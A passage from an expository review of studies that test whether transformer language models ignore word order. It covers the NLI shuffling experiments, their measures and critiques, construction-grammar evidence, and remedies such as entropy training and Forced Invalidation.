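# Do Language Models Ignore Word Order When They Build Sentence Meaning? The Shuffling Studies and the Evidence from Grammatical Constructions

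## What the claim says and what is needed to test it

"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, and only their order shows who bit whom. The claim of word order insensitivity is that a language model's output, or the internal representation behind it, changes little when the same words come in a different order. Several studies from 2020 and 2021 reached conclusions of this kind about transformers, the type of neural network used in nearly all current language models.

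Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Neural reality of argument structure constructions*, presented evidence against a view they summarised as the claim that models are "relatively insensitive to word order when constructing sentence meaning". "Relatively" allows for some effect of order, and "constructing sentence meaning" does not specify where to look for it. Li and colleagues cite Yu and Ettinger (2020), who examined how models represent short phrases, and Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), who shuffled the sentences of a reasoning test in *UnNatural Language Inference* and found that classifiers largely kept their answers. The two findings need separate treatment because a model's answers can stay the same while its internal representations change a good deal.

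### How a transformer receives word order

A transformer first turns each word into a vector, a long list of numbers. (Strictly, it works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) A stack of layers then revises these vectors, and each layer mixes information between words through an operation with the name attention. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and defined attention as a weighted sum:

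$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold three learned transformations of the word vectors, and $d_k$ is the dimension of the vectors in $Q$ and $K$. The product $QK^{T}$ compares every word with every other word, and softmax turns each word's scores into positive weights that add up to one. These weights determine how much of each vector in $V$ goes into the result.

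The formula does not use word position. In "dog bit man", the new vector for "dog" is a mix of the vectors for "dog", "bit" and "man", in proportions that depend on how "dog" compares with each of them. In "man bit dog", the comparisons are the same, so the new vector is identical. Every later layer starts from identical vectors, so its results are identical too. Cirrincione (2026), in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*, proves more generally that without a position signal, reordering the input only reorders the output in the same way. On a task with one answer per sentence, such a network is a bag-of-words model, meaning that its answer depends only on which words appear and how often.

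Transformers therefore need position information from somewhere else. Vaswani and colleagues added to each word vector a second vector of the same length that encodes the word's place in the sentence, so "dog" has a different input vector in first place than in third. *Position Information in Transformers* (Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze, 2021) shows that the score comparing two words then splits into four parts: word with word, word with position, position with word, and position with position. Shuffling a sentence changes every part except word with word. How much the other three parts count depends on what the model learned in training. Position vectors alone therefore do not settle the dispute, because a trained model may still give little weight to the order information they provide.

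Many later designs instead use the distance between two words when computing the attention score. Dufter and colleagues illustrate the reason with "Suddenly, the cat chased the dog". Adding "Suddenly" shifts the absolute position of every other word but leaves "cat" and "dog" the same distance apart.

Cirrincione states the theorem for any transformer, but the proof assumes that each word attends to the whole sentence. This is true of encoders, which most of the early shuffling studies used. Most models that generate text are decoders, in which each word attends only to itself and the words before it. Decoders can recover word order without position vectors. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, trained small decoders without these vectors on tasks such as reversing a string of digits, and the models reached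 more than 90 percent accuracy. Their explanation is that neighbouring words average over almost the same set of preceding words, so their vectors are similar, and the model can infer position from that similarity. The pattern appeared after a single layer, even in networks with random weights.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and contextual embeddings

Training usually happens in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns from large amounts of plain text by predicting words. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, selected 15 percent of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a marker, and trained an encoder to predict the originals from the context on both sides. The training text was about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. To fill in "the dog ___ the man", a model can use any clue that helps, whether from the neighbouring words or from their order.

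In fine-tuning, researchers train the pretrained model further on labelled examples of one task. Devlin and colleagues added a small output layer to BERT and let all of the model's parameters adjust, typically for three passes through the data. Fine-tuning can change how much the model relies on word order. If word choice alone predicts most of the labels, fine-tuning puts little pressure on the model to use order more, whatever it learned in pretraining.

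A word's contextual embedding is the vector that a model computes for it in a particular sentence. Older methods gave each word one fixed vector, so "bank" had the same vector beside "river" as beside "loan". Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that a single fixed vector explains on average less than 5 percent of the variation in a word's contextual embeddings, in BERT and in two other models of the time. Context therefore matters a great deal, but this does not show that word order does, because a word's vector would also vary from sentence to sentence if the model treated its neighbours as an unordered collection.

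### Natural language inference

Sinha and colleagues ran their shuffling tests on natural language inference (NLI). A model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The main English dataset for their work is MultiNLI, a collection of 433,000 pairs that Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built by showing people a premise and asking them to write one hypothesis for each label. These pairs come from it:

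- Entailment: the premise is "At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11", and the hypothesis is "The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11". Whenever the premise is true, so is the hypothesis.
- Neutral: the premise is "I am a lacto-vegetarian", and the hypothesis is "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". The second sentence may well be true of the speaker, but the first does not guarantee it.
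- Contradiction: in the premise, a caller recalls that "someone else noticed it" and that it was really funny. The hypothesis is "No one noticed and it wasn't funny at all".

For the test portion, four more people labelled each pair, and the majority label became the gold label, the answer that the dataset counts as correct. They did not always agree; one of them chose entailment for the lacto-vegetarian pair.

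A reader can often guess how the sentences in these pairs are related by matching words. The entailed hypothesis repeats nearly everything in its premise, and "no one" and "wasn't" suggest a contradiction before the reader has worked out the sentence. Williams and colleagues tested how well this works with a bag-of-words baseline, which represents each sentence as the sum of its word vectors, so it keeps premise and hypothesis apart but loses the word order within each. It scored about 65 percent on MultiNLI, where always guessing the most frequent label scores about 36 percent. On SNLI, an earlier dataset of image captions, it scored 81 percent. One of the best networks of the time, which processed words in sequence, scored only six to eight points higher on either dataset.

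Sentence pairs like the one about the dog and the man are rare in such data. Only 1.2 percent of MultiNLI hypotheses differ from their premise by a single added, replaced or moved word. A model could therefore score well without being tested on many items in which word order decides the label.

### Sentence patterns that carry meaning

Li and colleagues took their counter-evidence from construction grammar, a family of linguistic theories that describes knowledge of language as a store of constructions. A construction is a learned pairing of a form with a meaning. It can be a single word such as "jacuzzi", an idiom with an open slot such as "jog someone's memory", or a sentence pattern with no fixed words.

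Their example of why patterns matter is "he sneezed the napkin off the table". On the verb-centred view, which linguists call lexicalist, the verb determines the structure of its sentence. "Put" requires somebody who puts, a thing and a place, as in "Pat put the ball on the table". "Sneeze" requires only a sneezer, so the verb doesn't account for the napkin or the table, yet English speakers easily understand the sentence.

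A lexicalist can answer that a rule derives a second verb "sneeze", with the meaning of moving something by sneezing. The linguist Adele Goldberg objects that this multiplies verb senses beyond what is plausible. Goldberg (1998), in *The Relationships Between Verbs and Constructions*, points out that other languages do not have a separate word stem for moving things by sneezing, and cites a line from an Anne Tyler novel about "blinking the tears onto her cheeks", which would need yet another special sense. Her alternative is that the pattern itself contributes the meaning. Patterns of this kind are argument structure constructions, and Goldberg (2013), in *Argument Structure Constructions versus Lexical Rules or Derivational Verb Templates*, lists several for English:

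| Construction | Pattern | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditransitive | subject, verb, object, second object | X causes Y to receive Z | She gave him something. |
| Caused motion | subject, verb, object, path | X causes Y to move to or from Z | She put the ball in the box. |
| Resultative | subject, verb, object, adjective | X causes Y to become Z | She kissed him unconscious. |

Some of the evidence comes from nonsense verbs. When experimenters asked people what "moop" means in "She mooped him something", 60 percent answered "give", and the rest offered other kinds of transfer, such as "tell". The verb is invented, so the meaning could not have come from the verb itself. Sentences that fill a grammatical pattern with random or invented words are called Jabberwocky sentences, and Li and colleagues adapted the idea for language models.

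Goldberg accepts that verbs matter. "She told him the story" is fine but "she explained him the story" sounds odd, although the verbs mean nearly the same thing. Any theory has to record such facts verb by verb. The disagreement is over how much of a sentence's meaning comes from the verb and how much from the pattern.

Missing the pattern can cause translation errors. In *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models*, Weissweiler and colleagues (2023) used DeepL to translate "She sneezed the foam off her cappuccino" into German, Italian and Turkish, and none of the translations clearly conveyed that the sneeze removed the foam.

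Constructions can help test whether models use word order because an English sentence pattern is largely an arrangement of words. They do not isolate order perfectly, though. Shuffling the napkin sentence does not remove "off," so a bag-of-words model would still have a clue that something moved. "Pat kicked Chris the ball" has no such preposition, so only the word order shows who ends up with the ball.

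### Three claims under one name

People use "insensitive to word order" for at least three different claims, and evidence for one need not support the others.

The weakest version of the claim is that a classifier gives the same label after its input is shuffled. Shuffling tests measure this by counting how often the model still gives the original sentence's gold label. A bag-of-words model would keep every label, but so might a model that uses word order when it has to, if the labels in the dataset seldom depend on order. The words of a shuffled sentence also give clues to their original order, since a dog is more likely to bite a man than the reverse. A high score therefore reflects the dataset as well as the model.

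Other researchers examine a model's vectors to see whether they reflect order-dependent meaning. Before BERT, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, trained a classifier to tell from a sentence's vector which of two words came first. It was right 91 percent of the time on vectors from a recurrent network, which reads word by word. On plain averages of word vectors it still reached 70 percent, against 50 percent for guessing, mostly because some words tend to come before others in English.

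*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) uses vectors to measure how similarly pairs of models represent the same set of sentences. The similarity score was 0.47 for intact sentences and 0.44 when one model received paraphrases, but only 0.22 when one received the words in scrambled order. Scrambling made almost no difference in the first layer, and its effect grew with depth, which suggests that early layers mainly represent which words are present. A study of only early layers could therefore find insensitivity to word order in a model whose deeper layers are sensitive to it.

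Changing the word order changes a model's vectors through position information alone, so a change in a vector does not by itself show a change in represented meaning. Li and colleagues, who measured distances between contextual embeddings, acknowledge that these embeddings mix a word's meaning with information about the syntax around it. A vector may also contain information that never affects the model's output.

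The strongest claim is that a model cannot use word order at all. Testing it requires items in which order alone decides the answer. For example, the premise "the dog bit the man" entails the hypothesis "the dog bit the man" but not the hypothesis "the man bit the dog". Both hypotheses contain the same words, so a bag-of-words model must give them the same label and get one wrong. Two items that differ only in the feature under test form a minimal pair. This pair is a role reversal, which swaps the biter and the bitten while keeping the words. A model that reliably gets both right refutes the claim. A model that fails may be unable to use order, or its fine-tuning may never have required it to.

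If a model could not use word order, its answers would stay the same however the words were shuffled, and its vectors could not distinguish the biter from the bitten in a sentence like "The dog bit the man." But a model whose answers stay the same may still be able to use word order, so shuffling results alone cannot show that it is unable to.

The early results also may not extend to today's large models, because the first studies mostly tested encoders from 2018 to 2020. Sinha and colleagues used RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT with more pretraining; DistilBERT, a compressed BERT; BART-large, which joins an encoder to a decoder; and some older recurrent and convolutional networks. They trained every model on MultiNLI, a three-way labelling task, before testing it. BERT itself came in versions of 110 million and 340 million parameters, a small fraction of the size of today's large models,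 which are mostly decoders that answer questions from a prompt without fine-tuning on a single labelling task. Separate tests are needed to find out whether the shuffling results hold for them.

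## Shuffled sentences in natural language inference

Sinha and colleagues tested the weakest of these three claims, that a classifier keeps its label when the words of its input are reordered. They fine-tuned each network on ordinary MultiNLI (MNLI) pairs and shuffled only the test sentences. For each test pair, they drew 100 random permutations of the premise and 100 of the hypothesis, which gave 100 scrambled pairs. Each permutation moved every word to a new position within its own sentence.

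One premise, "Boats in daily use lie within feet of the fashionable bars and restaurants", became "restaurants and use feet of fashionable lie the in Boats within bars daily" after shuffling. Its hypothesis, "There are boats close to bars and restaurants", became "bars restaurants are There and to close boats". RoBERTa-large labelled the original pair as entailment, which is the gold label, and gave the shuffled pair the same label.

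Short sentences have too few orderings in which every word moves. Five different words have only 44, while six have 265. Sinha and colleagues therefore dropped every pair in which a sentence had fewer than six tokens. That left 6,655 of the 9,815 pairs in the main MNLI development set, but only 3,671 of the 9,824 in the SNLI test set, where short sentences are more common.

They also ran the MNLI-trained networks on ANLI, a harder dataset whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models. To check whether the effect was specific to English, they trained and tested some of the networks on OCNLI, a Chinese dataset.

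### Three hypothetical models

Sinha and colleagues first worked out how a model might respond to a scrambled pair, and described three possibilities:

- Model A treats scrambled sentences as meaningless and answers "neutral" every time.
- Model B tries to interpret them, fails, and picks one of the three labels at random.
- Model C ignores word order, so it gives the scrambled pair whatever label it gave the intact one. This is a bag-of-words model.

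The always-neutral model and the random guesser both use word order, at least enough that scrambling a sentence changes their behaviour. Only the bag-of-words model is completely insensitive to order.

### How the measures work

A model "accepts" a permutation if it gives the scrambled pair the gold label of the original. For test pair $i$ with gold label $y_i$, the share of accepted permutations is

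$$\text{Pr}_i=\frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\mathbb{1}\left[M(\hat p_{ij},\hat h_{ij})=y_i\right]$$

where $q$ is the number of permutations (100 here), $\hat p_{ij}$ and $\hat h_{ij}$ are the $j$-th scrambled premise and hypothesis, $M$ is the model's answer, and the bracket counts 1 if the answer matches and 0 if it doesn't.

The omega measures turn this into a score for the whole test set $D$. They count the pairs whose share of accepted permutations exceeds some threshold $x$:

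$$\Omega_x=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\mathbb{1}\left[\text{Pr}_i>x\right]$$

For $\Omega_{\max}$ the threshold is $1/|D|$, so small that a single accepted permutation out of 100 is enough. For $\Omega_{\text{rand}}$ the threshold is one third, the average share expected from random guessing among three labels.

The other two measures average the shares themselves, separately for pairs that the model gets right and wrong when they are intact:

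$$\mathcal{P}^c=\frac{1}{|D^c|}\sum_{i\in D^c}\text{Pr}_i\qquad\qquad \mathcal{P}^f=\frac{1}{|D^f|}\sum_{i\in D^f}\text{Pr}_i$$

$D^c$ contains the pairs that the model labels correctly in their normal word order. $D^f$ contains the "flipped" pairs, which the model mislabels in that order but labels correctly in at least one scrambled order.

Here is an invented test set with five pairs and ten permutations of each:

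| Pair | Answer on the intact pair | Accepted permutations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 10 of 10 |
| 2 | correct | 9 of 10 |
| 3 | correct | 2 of 10 |
| 4 | wrong | 3 of 10 |
| 5 | wrong | 0 of 10 |

Ordinary accuracy is 3 out of 5, or 60 percent. Pairs 1 to 4 each have at least one accepted permutation, so $\Omega_{\max}$ is 80 percent. Only pairs 1 and 2 have more than one third of their permutations accepted, so $\Omega_{\text{rand}}$ is 40 percent. $\mathcal{P}^c$ is the average of 100, 90 and 20 percent, which is 70 percent. $\mathcal{P}^f$ is 30 percent, because pair 4 is the only flipped pair.

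A bag-of-words model that gave the same five answers on the intact pairs would accept every permutation of pairs 1 to 3 and none of pairs 4 and 5. Its $\Omega_{\max}$ and $\Omega_{\text{rand}}$ would both equal its accuracy of 60 percent, its $\mathcal{P}^c$ would be 100 percent, and its $\mathcal{P}^f$ would be zero.

### What the networks scored

The first six rows give results on the main MNLI development set, in percent. The last two rows give calculated scores for a random guesser and a bag-of-words model.

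| Model | Accuracy, intact | $\Omega_{\max}$ | $\Omega_{\text{rand}}$ | $\mathcal{P}^c$ | $\mathcal{P}^f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 90.6 | 98.7 | 79.4 | 70.7 | 38.3 |
| BART-large | 90.2 | 98.9 | 78.4 | 68.9 | 39.3 |
| DistilBERT | 80.0 | 96.8 | 77.9 | 77.5 | 34.3 |
| BiLSTM (recurrent) | 66.2 | 92.5 | 71.1 | 80.0 | 35.1 |
| InferSent (recurrent) | 65.8 | 90.4 | 71.2 | 84.2 | 35.9 |
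| ConvNet (convolutional) | 63.1 | 92.6 | 68.4 | 77.3 | 34.0 |
| Random guesser | | 100 | 48 | 33 | 33 |
| Bag-of-words model | any | same as accuracy | same as accuracy | 100 | 0 |

The best-known number from this work is 98.7 percent, the share of MNLI pairs with at least one scrambled version that RoBERTa labels correctly. The random guesser scores even higher on this measure. Its chance of missing the gold label 100 times in a row is $(2/3)^{100}$, or about 2 in a billion billion, so its $\Omega_{\max}$ is effectively 100 percent. Sinha and colleagues concede in a footnote that the measure approaches 100 percent as the number of permutations grows.

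For the same reason, the rise from 90.6 to 98.7 percent does not mean that shuffling improves the model. To benefit from shuffling, someone would have to know the gold label and keep reshuffling until the model produced it. The rise is largest on ANLI. In the dataset's first round, RoBERTa's accuracy is 45.6 percent and its $\Omega_{\max}$ is 89.7 percent, which is still below what guessing would give.

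$\Omega_{\text{rand}}$ is harder to pass by luck. The model must give the gold label on at least 34 of a pair's 100 permutations, and random guessing achieves this 48 percent of the time. (Sinha and colleagues' appendix sets the threshold at 0.34 instead of one third, which requires 35 and lowers the figure to about 40 percent.) RoBERTa's 79.4 percent on MNLI is far above either figure, so something in the scrambled pairs is leading it to the gold label. Its 36.4 percent on the first round of ANLI is below both.

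The most informative column is $\mathcal{P}^c$. RoBERTa keeps the correct label on 70.7 percent of the permutations of pairs that it originally got right. Every permutation of a pair contains the same words, so only word order can explain why it gets the other 29.3 percent wrong. RoBERTa is therefore not a bag-of-words model. InferSent, an older recurrent network, comes closer to being one, keeping the correct label on 84.2 percent.

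The two kinds of measure rank the models in nearly opposite orders. BART and RoBERTa are the least sensitive to word order by $\Omega_{\max}$ but the most sensitive by $\mathcal{P}^c$. This would be expected if $\Omega_{\max}$ is high partly because models change their answers, since a model that gives more different labels over 100 permutations is more likely to give the gold one at least once. The flipped pairs are also consistent with this explanation, as RoBERTa's $\mathcal{P}^f$ of 38.3 percent is not much above the 33 percent expected from guessing.

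Based on the table, RoBERTa would score roughly 67 percent on a single random shuffle of each pair. Originally correct pairs contribute 64 points (90.6 percent times 70.7 percent), and flipped pairs add about 3 more. This score is more than 20 points below RoBERTa's score on the unshuffled pairs and roughly level with the bag-of-words baseline that Williams and colleagues trained on intact MNLI pairs, but it is also twice what guessing would give. "Largely insensitive to word order" and "heavily damaged by shuffling" are both defensible descriptions of this result.

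The pattern holds outside MNLI. RoBERTa's $\mathcal{P}^c$ is 76.0 percent on the SNLI test set and 72.6 percent on the Chinese OCNLI. The models predicted the gold label for all 100 permutations of more than a tenth of the MNLI and SNLI pairs, and InferSent and DistilBERT did so for more than a quarter.

### Were the models guessing?

Correct answers on scrambled pairs might be a matter of chance, so Sinha and colleagues computed the entropy of the probabilities each model assigned to the three labels, $\mathcal{H}(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$. Entropy is highest when each label gets one third and falls towards zero as the model puts all its probability on one label. A model that guesses, like Model B, would have high entropy. The transformers had low entropy on scrambled MNLI and SNLI pairs, with BART the lowest, while the older networks had higher entropy.

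Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, got a similar result with RoBERTa-base. They damaged MNLI inputs in nine ways, some by reordering words and others by deleting, repeating or replacing them. The model still assigned its chosen label an average probability of about 95 percent.

This is a good reply to the objection that the models are guessing, and it agrees with the $\Omega_{\text{rand}}$ result, but it does not show what their confidence is based on. Sinha and colleagues point out that neural networks tend to be overconfident on inputs unlike anything in their training data, so a confident answer to a scrambled pair need not mean that the model understands it. The entropy figures also cover only the permutations that received the gold label, so they do not show how confident the models were about the others.

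### Which permutations do models accept?

RoBERTa accepts some permutations of a pair and rejects others, whereas a model that ignored order would accept all or none. Sinha and colleagues therefore asked what the accepted permutations have in common.

One possible explanation is that some word pairs survive the shuffle. Even when every word has moved, two neighbours may still be side by side, as "the man" might be in a longer shuffled sentence. The BLEU-2 score measures this overlap. The models were more likely to accept permutations with higher BLEU-2, but overlap did not fully explain their acceptance, because the transformers still gave the gold label to 66 percent of the permutations in the lowest range (0 to 0.15).

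In a follow-up, Sinha and colleagues kept a quarter, half or three quarters of a sentence's words together as a block before shuffling, to get a wider range of overlap scores with the original sentence. Acceptance rose linearly with overlap, so the transformers respond to local order, though they can often do without it. Gupta and colleagues found the same tolerance when they reshuffled each hypothesis until no two words that were originally adjacent remained so. With the premise intact, RoBERTa-base still gave its original answer for 79 percent of MNLI pairs.

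The other candidate is more abstract. Words differ in the company they keep: "the" usually has a noun nearby, and "buy" usually has a buyer and a thing bought. Sinha and colleagues tagged every word in the training data with one of 17 parts of speech and recorded, for each word $w$, which tags tend to occur within a few positions of it. They then compared the $k$ most common of these tags with the $k$ most common tags around $w$ in a particular sentence $S$:

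$$\beta^{k}_{w,S}=\frac{1}{k}\,\left|\,\text{top}_k(w,\text{training data})\cap\text{top}_k(w,S)\,\right|$$

If three of four tags match, the word scores 0.75. The sentence's score is the average over all its words, and the ratio is the scrambled sentence's score divided by the intact sentence's score. A ratio near 1 means that the shuffle left words among their usual kinds of neighbours.

The share of accepted permutations rose with this ratio for RoBERTa, BART and DistilBERT, but stayed flat or fell for the recurrent and convolutional networks. Sinha and colleagues speculate that the transformers partly reconstruct the original sentence from what they know about which kinds of words go together. The evidence is only a correlation, but it suggests that the transformers have some knowledge of syntax, even though they seemed to ignore it.

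How much could such a reconstruction recover? Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, built a procedure that does it explicitly. It starts with the words in random order, cuts the sequence in several places, rearranges the pieces, and keeps the new order if GPT-2 (an early decoder language model) finds it more probable. It repeats this until the sentence stops improving. They fed the results to a BERT model that they had fine-tuned on normal MNLI:

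- With the original word order, it scored 83.7 percent.
- With random order, it scored 65.5 percent.
- With the order that the procedure had inferred, it scored 79.4 percent.

The drop to 65.5 percent shows that BERT relies on receiving words in a sensible order. The recovery to 79.4 percent shows that the words nearly determine that order, or at least an order that leads to the same label. The combined system of procedure and classifier has no access to the original order, so it is a bag-of-words model, yet its accuracy is within five percentage points of normal.

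Sinha and colleagues also tried the reverse experiment, fine-tuning on scrambled MNLI pairs and testing on intact ones. RoBERTa-large reached 87.7 percent, against 90.6 percent with normal training, and DistilBERT reached 76.0 against 80.0. They take this as more evidence that the models behave like bags of words. But the models may learn most MNLI labels from words alone while retaining the ability to read normal sentences from pretraining. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

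### Current language models and the clues in the dataset

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, repeated the shuffling test with large language models that had no fine-tuning on NLI. The prompt asked for one word: entailment, neutral or contradiction. To compare models with different starting accuracies, they computed the share of above-chance performance that survives,

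$$R=100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{shuffled}}-c}{s_{\text{intact}}-c}$$

where $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is chance, one third for NLI.

After a full shuffle, six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-27B, kept 32 to 52 percent of their above-chance performance on MNLI and 2 to 26 percent on ANLI. RoBERTa-large's estimated 67 percent accuracy in the 2021 experiment means it kept about 59 percent of its above-chance performance, but the shuffling rules differed, so the comparison is rough. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis moved words in blocks of three, which preserves more local order, the language models kept 50 to 72 percent on MNLI and 19 to 44 percent on ANLI.

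The most likely reason that shuffling hurts the same model far less on MNLI than on ANLI is that many MNLI labels can be guessed from words such as "not" and "never", which remain after any shuffle. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it reached 54.3 percent on MNLI but only 42 to 43 percent on ANLI. They then split the MNLI test items into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. When they shuffled the words, the open model OLMo 3 32B lost 10.2 points less on the items the classifier got right than on the rest, and the smaller OLMo 3 7B lost 6.7 points less.

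To check whether the giveaway words were responsible for the advantage, they also removed everything except nouns and verbs, which deleted "not" and "never", and the advantage reversed. However, the split did not predict robustness for every model. GPT-4o showed no reliable difference under shuffling, and because its training data are not public, it is hard to say what else it might be using.

Memorisation is another possible explanation, since MNLI is old and widely copied, and a model might recognise a test item even when it is scrambled. OLMo's pretraining data are public, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could search them for exact 13-word strings from the premises. Across five kinds of damage, the four models did no better on items whose premises appeared in the data than on the others. The search could detect only verbatim copies, so the result makes memorisation unlikely as the main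 cause but does not rule it out.

### Two experts against RoBERTa

As part of their case, Sinha and colleagues compared models with people by giving 200 scrambled MNLI pairs to two experts in NLI, one of them a linguist. The experts labelled 58.1 and 37.8 percent of the pairs correctly. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the experts "performed much worse than RoBERTa".

The comparison between RoBERTa and the two experts is unfair because the set included only scrambled pairs that RoBERTa had already accepted, so RoBERTa's score was 100 percent by construction. Half of the pairs came from $D^c$ and half from the pairs that RoBERTa mislabels when they are intact. On a random permutation of such a mixture, RoBERTa's expected score is the average of its $\mathcal{P}^c$ and $\mathcal{P}^f$, about 54.5 percent, which is between the two experts' scores.

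Even this correction is imperfect, because permutations that leave enough clues for RoBERTa may also be easier for people. A proper test would give people and RoBERTa the same random permutations, and would need more than two people, since these two experts' scores were so far apart. Both experts did better on pairs that RoBERTa classifies correctly when unshuffled (64.9 and 41.1 percent) than on the others (51.5 and 34.9 percent), which suggests that the experts and the model were using some of the same clues.

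Gupta and colleagues asked crowdworkers to label 450 damaged NLI items, reconstructing the sentences as best they could. The workers labeled 35 percent correctly, compared with 77 percent of undamaged items. But only 50 of the 450 items were plain random shuffles, and some of the other kinds of damage deleted half of the words. People find scrambled NLI hard, but neither study measured how much harder it is for them than for RoBERTa.

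### No correct answer and no way to refuse

All of these scores have a more basic problem. The scrambled sentence "Bars restaurants are There and to close boats" cannot be true or false, so nothing can entail or contradict it. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that inference between scrambled sentences is technically undefined.

Strictly speaking, even "neutral" is the wrong label for a meaningless input, because a neutral hypothesis must still be something that could be true or false. In Gupta and colleagues' formal account, the function $f$ that assigns the correct label to each input has no value for an input that shuffling has made meaningless. Crowdworkers judged 94 percent of the shuffled sentences they saw to be incomprehensible, compared with about 8 percent of the unshuffled ones.

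An NLI classifier has no label for inputs that aren't sentences. Its final layer divides a total probability of one among three labels, and the most probable label is the answer. The closest it can come to signaling that an input isn't a sentence is to give each label a probability of one third. Nothing in ordinary fine-tuning teaches it to do this, because every training example is meaningful and has a definite label.

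Sinha and colleagues think that a good model should be ambivalent about a scrambled pair, and they treat a confident label as a failure. But a person who was given the boat sentences in scrambled form and had to choose one of the three answers would probably try to work out the original sentences and answer for those. On that view, keeping the gold label is the best available response, and a model that always kept it would be very good at repairing sentences. The shuffling test alone can't distinguish such a model from one that ignores word order or merely responds to a "not".

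### Training models to notice

If the classifiers only lacked a reason to react to scrambled input, giving them one should change their behaviour. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa again, this time pairing each MNLI example $s$ with one scrambled version $\hat s$. The loss function rewards the correct label on $s$ and high entropy on $\hat s$:

$$L=-\log p_\theta(y\mid s)-\mathcal{H}\left(p_\theta(\cdot\mid\hat s)\right)$$

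Here $p_\theta$ denotes the model's label probabilities and $y$ is the gold label. The first term is the usual one for classification. The second pushes the model towards giving each label a probability of one third when the words are scrambled.

On MNLI, $\Omega_{\max}$ fell from 98.4 to 32.8 percent, while accuracy on intact pairs went from 90.5 to 90.8 percent. On the SNLI test set, $\Omega_{\max}$ fell from 98.3 to 32.9 percent, again with no loss of accuracy. It also dropped to about 33 percent on ANLI, even though the model had never seen scrambled ANLI pairs. Accuracy on intact ANLI pairs rose slightly in the first round and fell by one to three points in the other two.

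Sinha and colleagues remark that no model got close to zero and that there is room for better methods. But 33 percent is about as low as a model can score if it can't tell which label is correct. If it gives nearly equal probabilities to all three labels, a tiny fixed preference will make it choose the same label for almost every scrambled pair, and that label will match the gold one for a third of a balanced test set. To score lower, the model would have to avoid the gold label systematically, which it could only do by recognising it.

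*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) had already described training models to be uncertain on meaningless input. It addressed a different problem, in which models keep their answer while researchers delete word after word from the input. There too, entropy training left accuracy on normal examples intact.

Gupta and colleagues compared several remedies on MNLI, using all nine kinds of damage. Their untreated RoBERTa-base had an accuracy of 87.3 percent.

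| Remedy | Accuracy on intact pairs | Damaged inputs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Reject answers below a confidence threshold, no new training | 83.4 | 58.0 |
| Entropy training, then the same kind of threshold | 86.1 | 89.2 |
| Add "invalid" as a fourth label | 85.4 | 97.1 |

Even without new training, the threshold catches more than half of the damaged inputs, because the ordinary model is a little less confident about them than about real sentences. But the difference is too small to rely on, and using the threshold lowers accuracy by four points.

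Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023) developed the fourth-label approach into a general method in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*. For each normal training example, they add a scrambled one labelled "invalid". They shuffle single words, two-word blocks and three-word blocks in equal proportions, so the model also has to detect scrambled sentences that keep most of their local word order.

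BERT trained this way on MNLI flagged 99 percent of pairs with a fully shuffled premise or hypothesis and about 95 percent of those shuffled in blocks of three. It wrongly flagged 1.4 percent of intact pairs. On ANLI, which it had not trained on, it flagged at least 94 percent of shuffled pairs in every condition and no more than 1.3 percent of intact ones. The method also worked on an Arabic NLI dataset.

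These results are hard to reconcile with the strong claim that such models cannot use word order. The architecture and pretraining were the same as before. Only the fine-tuning data changed, along with the addition of a label in Forced Invalidation. A model has to use word order to tell a scrambled sentence from an intact one with the same words, and BERT learned to do this almost without error. It was insensitive to word order earlier because its training did not require it to use that information.

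One of Al-Negheimish and colleagues' side experiments suggests that the extra label matters as much as the extra data. They trained BERT to distinguish normal from scrambled Wikipedia sentences, then used it as the base of a system with no "invalid" option for DROP, a reading comprehension task. Despite BERT's earlier training, the system still gave the same answers to scrambled questions as to normal ones.

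Detecting a scrambled sentence is also much easier than using word order to determine a sentence's meaning. One improbable sequence of words, such as "are There and to", is enough to reveal a shuffle. "The man bit the dog" contains no such sequence, so a model could detect every shuffle in the test set and still confuse who bit whom.

Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested their models on pairs in which the hypothesis repeats part of the premise but does not follow from it. For instance, "The dog near the man barked" contains the words "the man barked", but it was the dog that barked. Normally trained BERT got only 0.6 percent of such pairs right because it almost always answered "entailment". With Forced Invalidation it got 38.1 percent. On a related type, in which the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, the score rose from 2.7 to only 11.5 percent. Learning to reject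 scrambled sentences made BERT somewhat better at reading well-formed ones, but it still got most of these pairs wrong.

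## Shuffling in other tasks and during pretraining

MNLI could be an unusual dataset, so the next step was to shuffle the input of other tasks. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, did this with GLUE, a collection of nine English tasks that was then the standard test of language understanding. They used the six tasks that have two possible answers and suited the comparison:

- CoLA: is this sentence acceptable English?
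- RTE: does the premise entail the hypothesis?
- QQP: do these two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing?
- MRPC: are these two sentences paraphrases?
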